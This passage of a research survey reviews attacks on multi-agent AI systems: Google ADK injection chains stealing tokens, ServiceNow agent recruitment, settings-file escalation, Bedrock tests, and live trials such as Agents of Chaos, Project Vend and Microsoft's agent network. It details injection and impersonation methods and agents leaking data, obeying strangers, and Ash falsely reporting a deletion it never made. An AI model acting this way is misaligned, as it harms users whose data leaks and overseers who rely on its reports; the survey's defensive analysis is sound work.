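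Many experiments use attacks written before the test begins. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li instead built 21 scenarios in which a language model plays the attacker and adapts its approach to the target's replies. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0% and 1%, so a test with one fixed attempt would have made the targets look almost perfectly safe.

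Human attackers adapt too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against agents running on 13 models. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. Attackers could see the whole conversation, which helped them.

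If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 140 independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which improves their chances, but a company may block an account that keeps trying.

Fixed attacks can make a testbed figure too low, while other simplifications can make it too high. Researchers often give their test agents broad permissions, whereas the builders whom Pan and colleagues questioned mostly restricted theirs. In Bappy and colleagues' pipeline, the reviewer and the critic were language models. A human reviewer might have stopped some of the attacks or approved them out of habit, but the experiment didn't test either possibility. Nobody knows how large these errors are, so a testbed figure could be too high or too low overall.

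### Ordinary traffic and synthetic traces

Deployed agents spend most of their time on harmless work, and testbeds contain little of it. This matters most for tools that try to detect attacks, since they have to avoid flagging harmless work. Companies rarely publish their logs, so some researchers use synthetic traces, which a language model writes to resemble real ones.

In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 35,026 traces from templates. The traces included attacks split between agents, in which one agent queries a database, another compresses the data and a third uploads it to an outside address. Del Rosario combined the traces with 45,825 examples from public datasets and trained a model to recognise attacks.

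The trained model answered 74% of 70 multiple-choice security questions correctly, but it classified only nine of 30 labelled traces correctly. Half of the traces were harmless, and the model labelled ten of those 15 malicious and the other five suspicious. One false alarm was a routine job that queried a database, made a PDF report and emailed it. Labelling every trace harmless would have scored 50%, compared with the model's 30%.

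Del Rosario blames the training data, about 90% of which concerned attacks. Adding a prompt explaining, with examples, that most business workflows are harmless changed nothing. Thirty traces are too few for a precise error rate, but a detector that clears none of 15 harmless traces has a serious problem.

A more basic limitation of synthetic traces as evidence about deployed systems is that their templates determine how many attacks there are, how many agents take part and what the attacks look like. Measuring these features only recovers the designer's choices. Del Rosario also warns that the templates may leave artificial patterns for a detector to learn and may miss unusual but legitimate workflows.

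Testing with too little ordinary traffic can hide how badly a detector would perform in use. Suppose, for illustration, that a more realistic mix of 100,000 workflows contains 100 attacks. A detector with Del Rosario's error rates would label 60 of the attacks malicious, along with about 66,600 harmless workflows. Fewer than one in a thousand of the workflows it flagged would be attacks, compared with almost half in the balanced test of 30 traces.

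## Attacks demonstrated on shipped multi-agent systems

Security researchers who attack shipped products encounter the default settings and account permissions that customers use, which laboratory systems rarely have. In a process known as vulnerability disclosure, they usually report a flaw privately to the vendor, wait for a fix, and then publish a detailed account of how the attack works. Most of these accounts describe one successful attack without giving the number of attempts.

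### Google's Agent Development Kit

The most detailed public case concerns Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), free software for building agents. Users have downloaded it more than 90 million times, according to Хакер's *Исследователи вынудили ИИ-агента Google атаковать собственный репозиторий* (2026), a Russian news report. Google develops the Python version in public on the code-hosting site GitHub, where anyone can open an issue to report a bug or make a request, or a pull request to propose a change to the code. A maintainer decides whether to merge the change.

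In mid-2026 two classes of agent worked on this repository. Public-facing agents read whatever strangers posted and labelled it or commented on it. More powerful agents could review or rewrite code, but they started only when someone with trusted status asked them to in a comment. In *I'll Just Call You*, written for the company Pillar Security, Lisichkin (2026) described how a stranger could use the public-facing agents to start the more powerful ones.

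The public triage agent posted its comments through a user account called adk-bot, and someone at Google had given that account the status of a collaborator, a trusted contributor. In Lisichkin's first attack, the failure crossed one trust boundary after another:

1. A stranger opens a pull request with an instruction for the triage agent in its description.
2. The triage agent follows the instruction and posts a comment that requests work from the review agent. The stranger's words now appear under adk-bot's name.
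3. The automation checks who wrote the comment, finds a collaborator, and starts the review agent with the comment as its instructions.
4. The review agent runs with an access token, a credential that lets software act on the repository. The attacker steals the token and can then edit other people's comments and submit reviews.

The token did not allow changes to the code, so an attacker would still need a maintainer to merge any malicious change. Lisichkin worked out how an attacker might fool one into doing so. The attacker would first earn some trust with honest contributions, then submit a pull request that mixed a real fix with malicious code. The attacker would then use the stolen token to make it look as though a colleague had requested an automated review and the reviewer had approved the change.

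Google then added new automation with the same weakness. One agent analysed new issues and commented as adk-bot, and another wrote code to fix an issue when a collaborator asked. A stranger could write an issue that made the first agent send that request to the second. Google had restricted the commands the second agent could run, but gaps in the restriction let an attacker run arbitrary code on the agent's host machine. Without having to fool anybody, the attacker could then steal the credentials held there, which were adk-bot's long-lived access token, a Google API key and a credential for a Google Cloud account.

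| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Lisichkin reports the first attack, and Google acknowledges it the same day |
| 5 June | Lisichkin reports the second attack |
| 9 June | Date on the patch in which Google deletes three of the workflows |
| 2 July | Lisichkin confirms that the workflows are gone |
| 9 July | Google declines to pay for the first report |
| 16 July | Google tells Lisichkin that it rates the impact of the second attack as reduced |
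| 21 July | Google confirms that it has fixed the second problem |
| 3 August | Pillar publishes, with Google's decision on a second reward still pending |

Google's reward panel publicly credited Lisichkin for the first report but paid no money, because a maintainer still had to merge the malicious change and Google does not pay for attacks on its software supply chain that depend on tricking a person. That reasoning fairly reflects how far the attacker still was from shipping malicious code, but it accounts less well for the weakness between the agents, because the forged review was designed to mislead the maintainer Google was relying on.

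### What happened on the real repository

Lisichkin ran the first attack in a laboratory copy of the setup, using his own accounts. The triage model ignored his instruction at first, but complied after he presented it as part of the repository's normal procedure.

Another researcher had already made part of the path work on the live system by getting Google's triage agent to print a marker the researcher chose, which showed that outsiders could influence what adk-bot posted. The evidence for the step from adk-bot to the review agent comes only from the copy and from Google's public configuration files.

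The evidence for the second attack is less clear. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) describes a controlled demonstration that ran code and extracted the bot's token. The Hacker News asked Pillar what environment the demonstration used but had no answer when it published the article.

Nobody outside Google knows how much damage the credentials could have done. Lisichkin notes that the bot's token may have had quite narrow powers, though he calls it "broadly scoped" in his timeline, and that public evidence can't show whether it could change the main code directly. Google told him the cloud account could use Vertex AI, its service for running models, within a project reserved for managing GitHub. Google also said code went through a further internal import and review before it reached the company's codebase.

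No victim is known, and The Hacker News and Хакер both report no sign of a real attack or a compromised release. Lisichkin did give Google a log of injection attempts that other people had made on the repository. Experimenters usually decide how much a system is exposed to attack, but here other people had already tried to attack it, though some or all of them may have been researchers.

### Did the attack need two agents?

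In the first attack, the triage agent had only three tools, for viewing, labelling and commenting on pull requests, and a stranger could not start the review agent. Neither agent alone gave the attacker the token, so the attack fits the description of a composition-induced failure.

This conclusion doesn't require a repeated experiment, because the check between the agents was ordinary code. If adk-bot had lacked trusted status, the same comment would not have triggered anything. The cause also has little to do with how intelligent either agent was. Any trusted bot would have passed the same check if a stranger could make it repeat a chosen sentence.

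The second attack is less clearly a multi-agent failure. The public analysis agent ran from the same script as the fixing agent, and The Hacker News found that its workflow had the same three credentials. If it also had the same tools, an attacker might have been able to steal everything from the analysis agent's machine without involving the fixing agent. The published account describes an attack through both agents and doesn't report a test of the analysis agent alone.

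An earlier Pillar disclosure makes this alternative more plausible. In *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026), the attack required only a single agent, which sorted issues for Google's Gemini CLI coding tool. The attacker stole a token from that agent's machine and used it to start an ordinary automated job that had greater powers and contained no agent.

### ServiceNow's agents and a low-privileged user

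Pillar called the ADK case the first practical, real-world exploitation of one agent through another in a production system. Several earlier disclosures could also be called the first, and one closely resembles the invented shop's refund.

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find and call on one another without anyone planning in advance which agents will do so. Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, found that three default settings made this possible: the standard language models supported it, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and every published agent was discoverable. An administrator could therefore connect a harmless agent to a powerful one without realising it.

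Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then created a user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he submitted a ticket containing hidden instructions for whichever agent read it.

When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read them. Both agents acted with the administrator's permissions. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to send data out by email.

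The access controls blocked the low-privileged user from opening the restricted ticket directly, but failed when an agent with someone else's authority read text the first user had written. The attacks also depended on the tools running without supervision, and Costello recommends that a person approve powerful actions.

It's harder to say how much the second agent contributed. Costello does not report whether the result would have been the same if the administrator had asked the record-keeping agent itself to process the malicious ticket. It might well have been, in which case automatic discovery amplified an existing weakness by giving attackers another way in through a harmless-looking agent.

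ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello largely agreed about the cause. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him as saying that "it isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings.

### Was Google's case the first?

Other researchers had shown one agent compromising another before the ServiceNow disclosure. Many programmers use two coding agents on the same files. Johann Rehberger demonstrated that an attacker who hijacks GitHub Copilot can make it change Claude Code's settings (*Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, Embrace The Red, linked in September 2025 by Willison, 2025). The next time the programmer starts Claude Code, it loads the new settings and runs the attacker's code. Some vendors had already blocked agents from changing their own settings, but the agents could still change each other's.

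The two products exchange no messages, but their shared files make them a multi-agent system in the sense used here. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, did not consider the demonstration severe enough for an immediate fix. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, independently found the same route and reported in March 2026 that it still worked.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building company agents, has a feature that lets those agents use one another's abilities. Zenity Labs examined this feature in *Connected Agents*. According to *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* (Underhill, 2025), the researchers demonstrated how an attacker could abuse it to gain hidden access to a company's systems.

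A real attempt by one agent to attack another also came before the ADK disclosure. In February 2026, a GitHub account that described itself as an autonomous agent attacked at least seven public repositories. Writing for the security company StepSecurity, Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that the GitHub account used a doctored instruction file to try to manipulate a Claude-based code reviewer on one of them. The reviewer refused twice and warned the maintainers. Its tools would not have let it change files even if it had complied.

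In the same campaign, the attacker also stole a token from the project behind Trivy, a popular security scanner, and used it to delete years of releases. That theft exploited an ordinary mistake in the project's automation and did not go through an AI agent. It would therefore count as an "attack by AI" but not as an attack that crossed between agents, a category that would include only the failed attempt on the reviewer.

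Pillar's claim to be first therefore holds only in the narrow sense that one agent in a company's live automation could start a second, more privileged one. Even then, the full attack was carried out only in a laboratory, although the weakness was in production. Lisichkin's poster for the DEF CON security conference, also titled *I'll just call you*, describes the finding more defensibly as "one of the first documented agent-to-agent paths" towards compromising a software supply chain.

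### Amazon Bedrock and a teaching example

In *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the multi-agent feature of Amazon Bedrock, a service developers use to build applications on language models. A supervisor agent coordinates a set of specialist agents. In a second mode, a router sends simple requests directly to a specialist and passes the rest to the supervisor.

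Unit 42 tested a sample application that Amazon publishes for training workshops, not a customer's application, and ran it in the researchers' own accounts. The application has a supervisor agent and three specialist agents: one forecasts energy use, one advises on solar panels and one reduces peak demand. The researchers attacked it as ordinary users of the chatbot.

The researchers first worked out which mode the application was using, then which specialist agents it had. They then got messages to a chosen specialist unaltered and made it act on them. One specialist revealed the substance of its instructions, and another described its tools. The solar-panel agent created a false support ticket asking for a refund and free credits. The company and its customers were fictional, so no money was at stake.

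Unit 42 ran these tests with Amazon's guardrail against prompt attacks turned off, and without the step that screens requests before the supervisor sees them. The researchers found no flaw in Bedrock itself, and the guardrail stopped all of the attacks when they turned it on.

The comparison with and without the guardrail is a useful control that most disclosures lack. It shows only that an application with default prompts and no guardrail can pass a hostile request from its supervisor to a specialist, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title might suggest. The number of real applications exposed this way depends on how many customers leave the guardrail off, which the researchers couldn't measure by testing in their own account. The guardrail blocked every attack they tried, but they had developed those attacks without it, so an attacker who adapted to it might get through.

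An attack can also spread between agents without persuading any language model. Varonis, a security company, found such a flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX, a service for building chatbots (*Rogue Agent*, 2026). Agents in the same project shared an environment for running custom code, so someone with permission to edit one agent could take over the environment, read conversations with the other agents and insert false messages. According to The Hacker News (2026), the realistic attacker was an insider or someone who had compromised a developer's account.

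| System | Where the attack ran | What connected the agents | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK, first attack | Researcher's copy of the automation | Comments from a trusted account | Hardened the repository, paid no reward |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | Agents and users that the researcher set up | Automatic discovery, on by default | Called it intended, clarified the documentation |
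| GitHub Copilot and Claude Code | Researcher's own demonstration | Settings files that both could reach | Microsoft saw no need for an immediate fix |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's training sample in the researchers' accounts | A supervisor or router that passes on requests | Confirmed that its protections block the attacks |
| Google Dialogflow CX | Researchers' own cloud environment | A shared environment for running code | Fixed the flaw fully by June 2026 |

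### What one successful attack can establish

A good disclosure shows that an attack can work on a product as the vendor ships or configures it. The invented shop's overly trusting accounts agent is realistic, since Google and ServiceNow both shipped systems that could act on a stranger's text with an insider's authority.

The evidence is strongest for the parts of these systems that are ordinary code. Anyone could read the rule that let adk-bot start the review agent, and the rule would produce the same result every time. Whether a model follows an instruction varies from run to run, so a single successful attack is much harder to interpret.

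If a researcher plans a single attempt and it works, a true success rate below 5% is a poor explanation, because it would produce that result less than one time in 20. If the researcher instead rewrites the message until a version works, one success is compatible with almost any rate above zero. Lisichkin's first drafts failed, and he doesn't say how many there were.

Researchers sometimes remove a model's resistance to injection on purpose. For the Gemini CLI attack, Lisichkin copied Google's automation and relaxed the agent's instructions to show what an attacker could do after a successful injection. This test did not measure how likely the injection was to succeed. But he had already made a similar agent on a live Google repository publish real credentials in a public issue, which he blanked immediately. The live test is stronger evidence that an injection can succeed, but it exposed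 real secrets, which helps explain why researchers prefer to test on copies.

Vendors can judge how common a weakness is better than outside researchers can, because they can see many customers' systems. Microsoft (2026) reports that it repeatedly sees agents that companies have shared too widely, left open without a login or given excessive privileges. This is closer to evidence of frequency than any single disclosure, though "repeatedly" doesn't specify how often the weaknesses occur.

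The absence of known victims is also better evidence that no attack occurred in some cases than in others. A malicious issue on a public repository such as ADK's would normally leave a visible trace, although an attacker with a stolen token might have edited or deleted it. Varonis knew of no exploitation of the Dialogflow flaw before Google fixed it, but this is weak evidence because the customer's logs did not record the critical change, and victims could easily have missed an attack.

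Publishing a vulnerability can affect the chance of an attack. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) disclosed on 9 February that a stranger could hijack the agent that sorts issues for Cline, a coding tool, and reach the credentials for publishing new versions. Eight days later, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to an instruction hidden in an issue's title and raises the question of whether the attacker found the method in Khan's post.

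The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that about 4,000 developers' systems received the unauthorised version of Cline in eight hours. That version installed OpenClaw without permission, but *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, states that it delivered no malicious code. The case shows that a demonstrated attack on an issue-sorting agent can become a real one within days, but not that multi-agent attacks are common, because the Cline agent worked alone.

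Databases can blur this difference. The OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated explanation, classifies the ADK case as an incident and describes the harm as more than potential, based only on the demonstrated attack paths. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, describes the ServiceNow finding as "risk research, not an incident report", a label that fits both cases better.

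### Who looks, and what gets published

Most of these disclosures come from companies that sell protection against the problem they describe. AppOmni (2025) launched a monitoring product for ServiceNow's agents in the same month its finding made the news, and Costello promotes the product in the technical account. Lisichkin ends the account of the Gemini CLI attack by offering Pillar's product for finding similar agents.

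A commercial interest in the findings doesn't make them false. Google changed its repository in response to Pillar's reports, and ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour Costello described. The commercial interest is a better reason to discount claims of importance, such as being first, and to check the test conditions. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) takes roughly this approach to another Zenity report. The writer distrusts security companies' reports because so many are overhyped, but still found this one sobering. The researchers had attacked a replica of an agent built by the consultancy McKinsey.

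Access influences the selection at least as much. Pillar Security found Google's vulnerable automation by scanning public workflow files, and its *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes another case from the same area. Several disclosures about Google's repositories may mean that Google made the same mistake repeatedly, that Pillar kept looking there, or both.

Reward rules encourage researchers to prefer certain kinds of attack. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that Google paid $1,337 for an attack that made an agent reveal a key. GitHub first dismissed a similar finding about Copilot as a known design limitation, then reopened the report and paid $500. Under Google's rules, a researcher who finds that one agent can mislead another has good reason to develop the attack until it steals something without human help.

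Attacks that end with a person approving a bad action are therefore probably under-represented. This matters because Pan and colleagues found that most builders keep a person closely involved with their agents, so deployed systems may more typically fail through a misled approver than through fully automatic theft. Pillar published the ADK attack although it earned no reward, but Pillar had a commercial reason to do so, and an independent researcher might have moved on to something that paid.

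Whether a vendor classifies a behaviour as a flaw affects the record too. ServiceNow treated the behaviour between its agents as intended and changed only the documentation, so a researcher who counted security patches would miss it. Costello also reported a flaw that let attackers impersonate ServiceNow users. According to the news aggregator Particle News, that flaw received a patch, a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and a CVE number, which identifies it in the public register of software flaws.

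## Live trials: agents placed among real people and accounts

A security disclosure usually describes an attack that its author set out to build. A live trial can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, because people interact with the agents freely. However, the participants know it is an experiment, and many try to make the agents fail.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed public example, which took place in February 2026. The trial began as a weekend experiment, according to Northeastern University, where many of the researchers work.

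Six agents ran for two weeks on OpenClaw. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn shared one server on Discord, a group-chat service, and used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Doug and Mira shared a second server and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, and a lasting memory stored in text files. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite any of its files, including its own instructions.

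Every agent had an owner, the person in charge of it, though Jarvis's owner was fictional. Twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents through Discord and email, mostly as non-owners with no authority over them.

People prompted most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes or run a job at a set time, but scheduled jobs often failed until an upgrade partway through the trial. Even after the upgrade, the agents rarely scheduled work unless their owners told them to. The trial therefore shows more about how agents respond to people than about how they behave when left alone together.

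Five of the eleven main case studies describe outsiders getting an agent to act without its owner's approval. Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine. Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number but handed over the whole email that contained it. An impostor took control of Ash. In an experiment after the two weeks, Ash sent all its contacts a false warning about a dangerous man. Another researcher planted instructions in a document that Ash consulted.

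Ash gave in to pressure in two cases. In one, it reset its own email to protect a stranger's secret. In the other, it had published six researchers' names without asking, and one of them rejected every apology until Ash agreed to delete the names from its memory and leave the server. However, Ash refused to delete its whole memory file, and it stayed on the server after its owner intervened.

Two cases concern wasted resources. In one, ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each were enough to stop an email server working. In the other, a non-owner started a conversation between the agents Ash and Flux that had no end point.

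The remaining two cases were not attacks. In one, Kimi K2.5's provider repeatedly cut off Quinn's replies on politically sensitive subjects with an "unknown error". In the other, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers.

### Taking over an agent by changing a name

A researcher kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name on Discord to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, was not Chris's.

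The researcher next opened a new private channel under the false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation in the new channel, and it accepted the name as proof of identity. It then followed the impostor's instructions to wipe the files that held its memory and tool settings, change its own name, and reassign administrative access.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's instructions, so that the agent can check it in every channel. A check in ordinary code would be more reliable, because persuasion doesn't work on code. But the attack on Google's repository showed that even a coded check fails if a stranger can make a trusted account pass on a message.

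Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Nobody counted the failures, so the case can't show how often impersonation works.

### A constitution with holidays

Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server on a web page that the researcher could edit. Ash saved the link in its memory. The researcher later added "holidays" with special rules, including "Agents' Security Test Day", when Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. When the researcher asked Ash to check which day it was, Ash read the rules and sent Flux a manipulative email. The researcher also added a list of banned members. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people on the list from the server.

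Ash also sent the link to Jarvis, although the researcher had not told it to. Shapira and colleagues describe this as extending the attacker's control to a second agent, but their evidence shows only that the planted rules reached Jarvis. Their account doesn't describe Jarvis following the rules or Flux shutting down.

### The deleted secret that was still there

Shapira asked Ash by email to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but then revealed publicly that a secret existed, so Shapira asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After more pressure, it proposed resetting its whole email account, asked for confirmation twice, and reported that the reset was complete and the secret deleted.

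Ash had only removed the email software's set-up from its own machine. Chris checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there. The owner had to reinstall the email connection by hand, and the secret was no safer than before. The paper's discussion describes the agent as having deleted the owner's "entire mail server", which overstates the damage.

A false report of success may matter more in a pipeline than it did here. Chris could look in the mailbox, but an orchestrator that receives the message "deleted" will often have no reason to check and will plan its next steps as if the deletion had happened. Shapira and colleagues make a similar point about people and programs that rely on an agent's account of what it has done.

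### Attacks that failed

In five further cases, the planned attack failed. One researcher tried to get an agent to post a disguised message that would have recruited other agents to spread false information. The agent decoded the message and refused. It also ignored instructions hidden in an image and rejected more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. An agent refused to forge the sender of an email, and Jarvis, which had already leaked private emails, refused to alter the stored copies.

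A researcher posing as Andy, the owner of the agents Doug and Mira, emailed them claiming that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents rejected the story after asking Andy's Discord account about it, and each treated the other's agreement as further support. The email had described that Discord account as stolen, so if the story had been true, the same method would have led them to trust the impostor.

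Doug also warned Mira about an attack. Shapira had separately asked both agents to move a file. Doug had refused, but Mira had complied. When Andy reminded the agents to deal with their email, each posted a summary of its recent work in a shared channel. Doug recognised the request in Mira's summary and called it social engineering (manipulating someone into giving access). Mira agreed to refuse such requests from Shapira and asked Andy for guidance.

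The warning came too late to stop the file being moved, and the account includes no later request that tested whether Mira kept to the new policy. Still, nobody had told the agents to share information about suspicious people. Agents that can warn each other can also spread false accusations, and this exchange gave Shapira the idea for the false-warning experiment.

### Which cases needed a second agent

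Nobody reran the cases with the links between agents removed, but the accounts are detailed enough to judge what would probably have happened.

| If agents could not reach one another | Case studies |
|---|---|
| The failure would remain | Obeying non-owners, leaking private emails, the takeover of Ash, the false warning, the email reset, giving in to repeated demands, the overloaded email server, Quinn's cut-off replies |
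| Part of the failure would remain | The planted constitution, wasted resources |
| The event would disappear | Doug teaching Mira, which was not a failure |

The false warning belongs in the first row because only human recipients are known to have reacted to it. Ash also tried to post it on Moltbook, the social network for agents, but an unrelated account suspension prevented this. The case therefore doesn't show other agents believing or repeating the claim.

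A lone agent given the planted constitution would still have followed its rules and banned people. The email to Flux and the link sent to Jarvis required other agents, so interaction amplified a failure that one agent could have had alone. Similarly, only some of the wasted resources depended on interaction. Ash, on its own, started two background programs with no end point, but its long exchange with Flux required both agents.

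Flux read its own Discord messages as if a second copy of itself had written them, and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. Shapira and colleagues regard this confusion as unique to communication between agents. But Flux was confused by its own messages, so a lone agent might make the same mistake in any channel that showed it its own posts.

Kodathala attributed seven of the eleven cases to failures of identity or authorisation, two to exhausted resources, and two to other causes. This fits the table, because an agent that can't tell who is giving it orders is vulnerable whether or not it works with other agents.

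### What two weeks of logs can show

The trial's records are unusually complete. *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), which analyzes three of the trial's bots, counts 335 sessions and 707 edits to those agents' files over 22 days. The team also published chat logs and linked the paper's claims to them where it could. Readers can compare what an agent reported with what it did, which is rarely possible when something goes wrong inside a company.

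Good logs can also expose mistakes in the research. According to the paper, the exchange between Ash and Flux lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small units of text that models process. On the project's website, Shapira (2026) writes that it lasted about one hour, after which both agents ended their own scheduled jobs. The team had Claude Code check the paper against the logs while building the website, so the shorter figure may be a correction, though the website includes no explanation of the difference. If the exchange lasted only an hour, it is a much weaker example of runaway behaviour.

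Even with complete logs, a failure rate can't be calculated from this trial. Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, not estimating how common they are, and they did not document every failed attempt. They also did not test the two models with the same set of attacks, so the trial can't show which model was safer.

There were no matched controls either. The closest comparison is the request to move a file, which Doug refused and Mira carried out, even though both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had the same owner. One agent's response is therefore a poor guide to what another agent on the same model will do.

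The participants were AI researchers whom the team had encouraged to break things, so the agents faced far more attacks than an ordinary assistant would. The agents' permissions were also unusual. In a revised web version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that, in building what they call a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system", they departed from OpenClaw's default settings and ignored its security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent.

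Each agent in the trial ran on an isolated machine, which is stricter than common practice, since OpenClaw on a personal computer can by default reach all the files and accounts there. But the agents still had far more freedom than most of the company systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed, so the trial is better evidence about loosely managed personal assistants than about a bank's pipeline.

### A shop with an agent for a manager

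Project Vend gave agents a job, a budget and paying customers. In the first phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a single agent called Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling goods at a loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on a newer model, had better tools and worked with two new agents. Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, setting sales targets and ruling on requests for discounts. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise.

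With the manager in place, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each one gave up the full value of a sale. Anthropic concludes that the manager did not help much and may have made things worse.

The manager's effect can't be isolated because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same phase. Employees also gradually grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so discounts may have fallen partly because fewer people were asking for them.

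The manager was a weak safeguard, plausibly because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing the price of onions for a later date, both agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that American law bans onion futures. Clothius did better, which Anthropic attributes partly to its separate role.

One employee also claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the new chief executive. Claudius believed the claim, confused naming the agent with choosing a leader, and announced that a human employee had won the job. The project's overseers had to restore the agent manager. The link-removal test suggests the failure was inherited, because the employee had to deceive only Claudius.

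### The newsroom coup

Anthropic then let journalists test the system. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a three-week trial that began in mid-November. At first, Claudius ran the newsroom's shop alone, using Sonnet 3.7. It was strict when it had a handful of users but became more lenient once nearly 70 journalists could bargain with it. One reporter persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, to hold a two-hour giveaway. Another cited a fake company rule, and Claudius cut every price to zero.

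Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt. A journalist had to approve purchases in this version, so human approval evidently did little to stop the spending. But the reporters were there to test the agent and were enjoying themselves, so an employee responsible for the money might have been stricter.

After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added a manager agent, Seymour Cash. The agents refused price cuts for a while. Then a reporter produced forged documents purporting to show that the company's board had suspended the manager's powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius warned the manager that the board notes looked fabricated, and the manager told it to demand confirmation from a board member. After the two agents discussed it further, the manager accepted the supposed board decisions and everything became free again.

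Both agents had recognised the fraud before they failed, and their conversation may have weakened that initial judgement. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest instead that the growing message history made it harder for the model to keep track of its goals. That could also happen to an agent working alone, and Claudius had already given away its stock when it had no manager.

The newsroom trial is a poor test of whether a manager helps, because other things changed when the manager was added. The second version also used a new model and let Claudius place orders of up to $80 without approval, and the journalists had had a week's practice. Anthropic told the newspaper that the model had fewer guardrails than the version its customers use. The trial lost real money, but to people Anthropic had invited to take it.

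### More than a hundred agents at Microsoft

In other trials, people do less of the activity. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, and the agents could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and vote on one another's posts. They had been active for weeks before the tests.

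The researchers attacked the network in four ways:

- They sent one agent a message asking it to disclose private data and pass the request on. All six agents in the test group did so, and the message circulated for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 calls to the models.
- They got one agent to post a false accusation against another, then nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence.
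- They created three agents that vouched for one another about a fictional audit. Many of the targets disclosed information, and one added the attacker's text to its own instructions.
- They asked an agent to befriend another agent and report back. It wrote its own friendly questions and obtained medical details, with no trace of the attacker in its messages.

There is evidence that other agents repeated and embellished the false accusation, but no such evidence for the false warning in *Agents of Chaos*. The resulting pile-on is also a clear case of a failure that requires many agents.

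Microsoft Research states that none of the four patterns can be reproduced by testing agents in isolation, which is true of the full patterns but not necessarily of every step. The first agent to receive the circulating message might have disclosed its data just as readily if it had no other agent to forward the message to. People with three fake accounts might have fooled a lone agent as easily as three fake agents did. The researchers don't report any attempt to request the medical details directly, so it isn't clear how much the go-between helped.

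The count of six out of six is also closer to a single observation than to six independent ones, because all six disclosures belong to one chain that started with one message.

Some agents became more resistant to attacks. One wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post on the forum, and others later echoed it while refusing ones that had worked before. This resembles Doug's warning to Mira on a larger scale. Microsoft Research gives no before-and-after success rates, so it is unclear how much protection this gave.

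In an earlier Microsoft Research experiment with a simulated marketplace, GPT-4o was vulnerable to prompt injection but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. The live platform ran on OpenAI's models, so it differed from the Claude test in both model and setting. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a large live network defeats models that are safe in a small simulation.

### Tests with newer models

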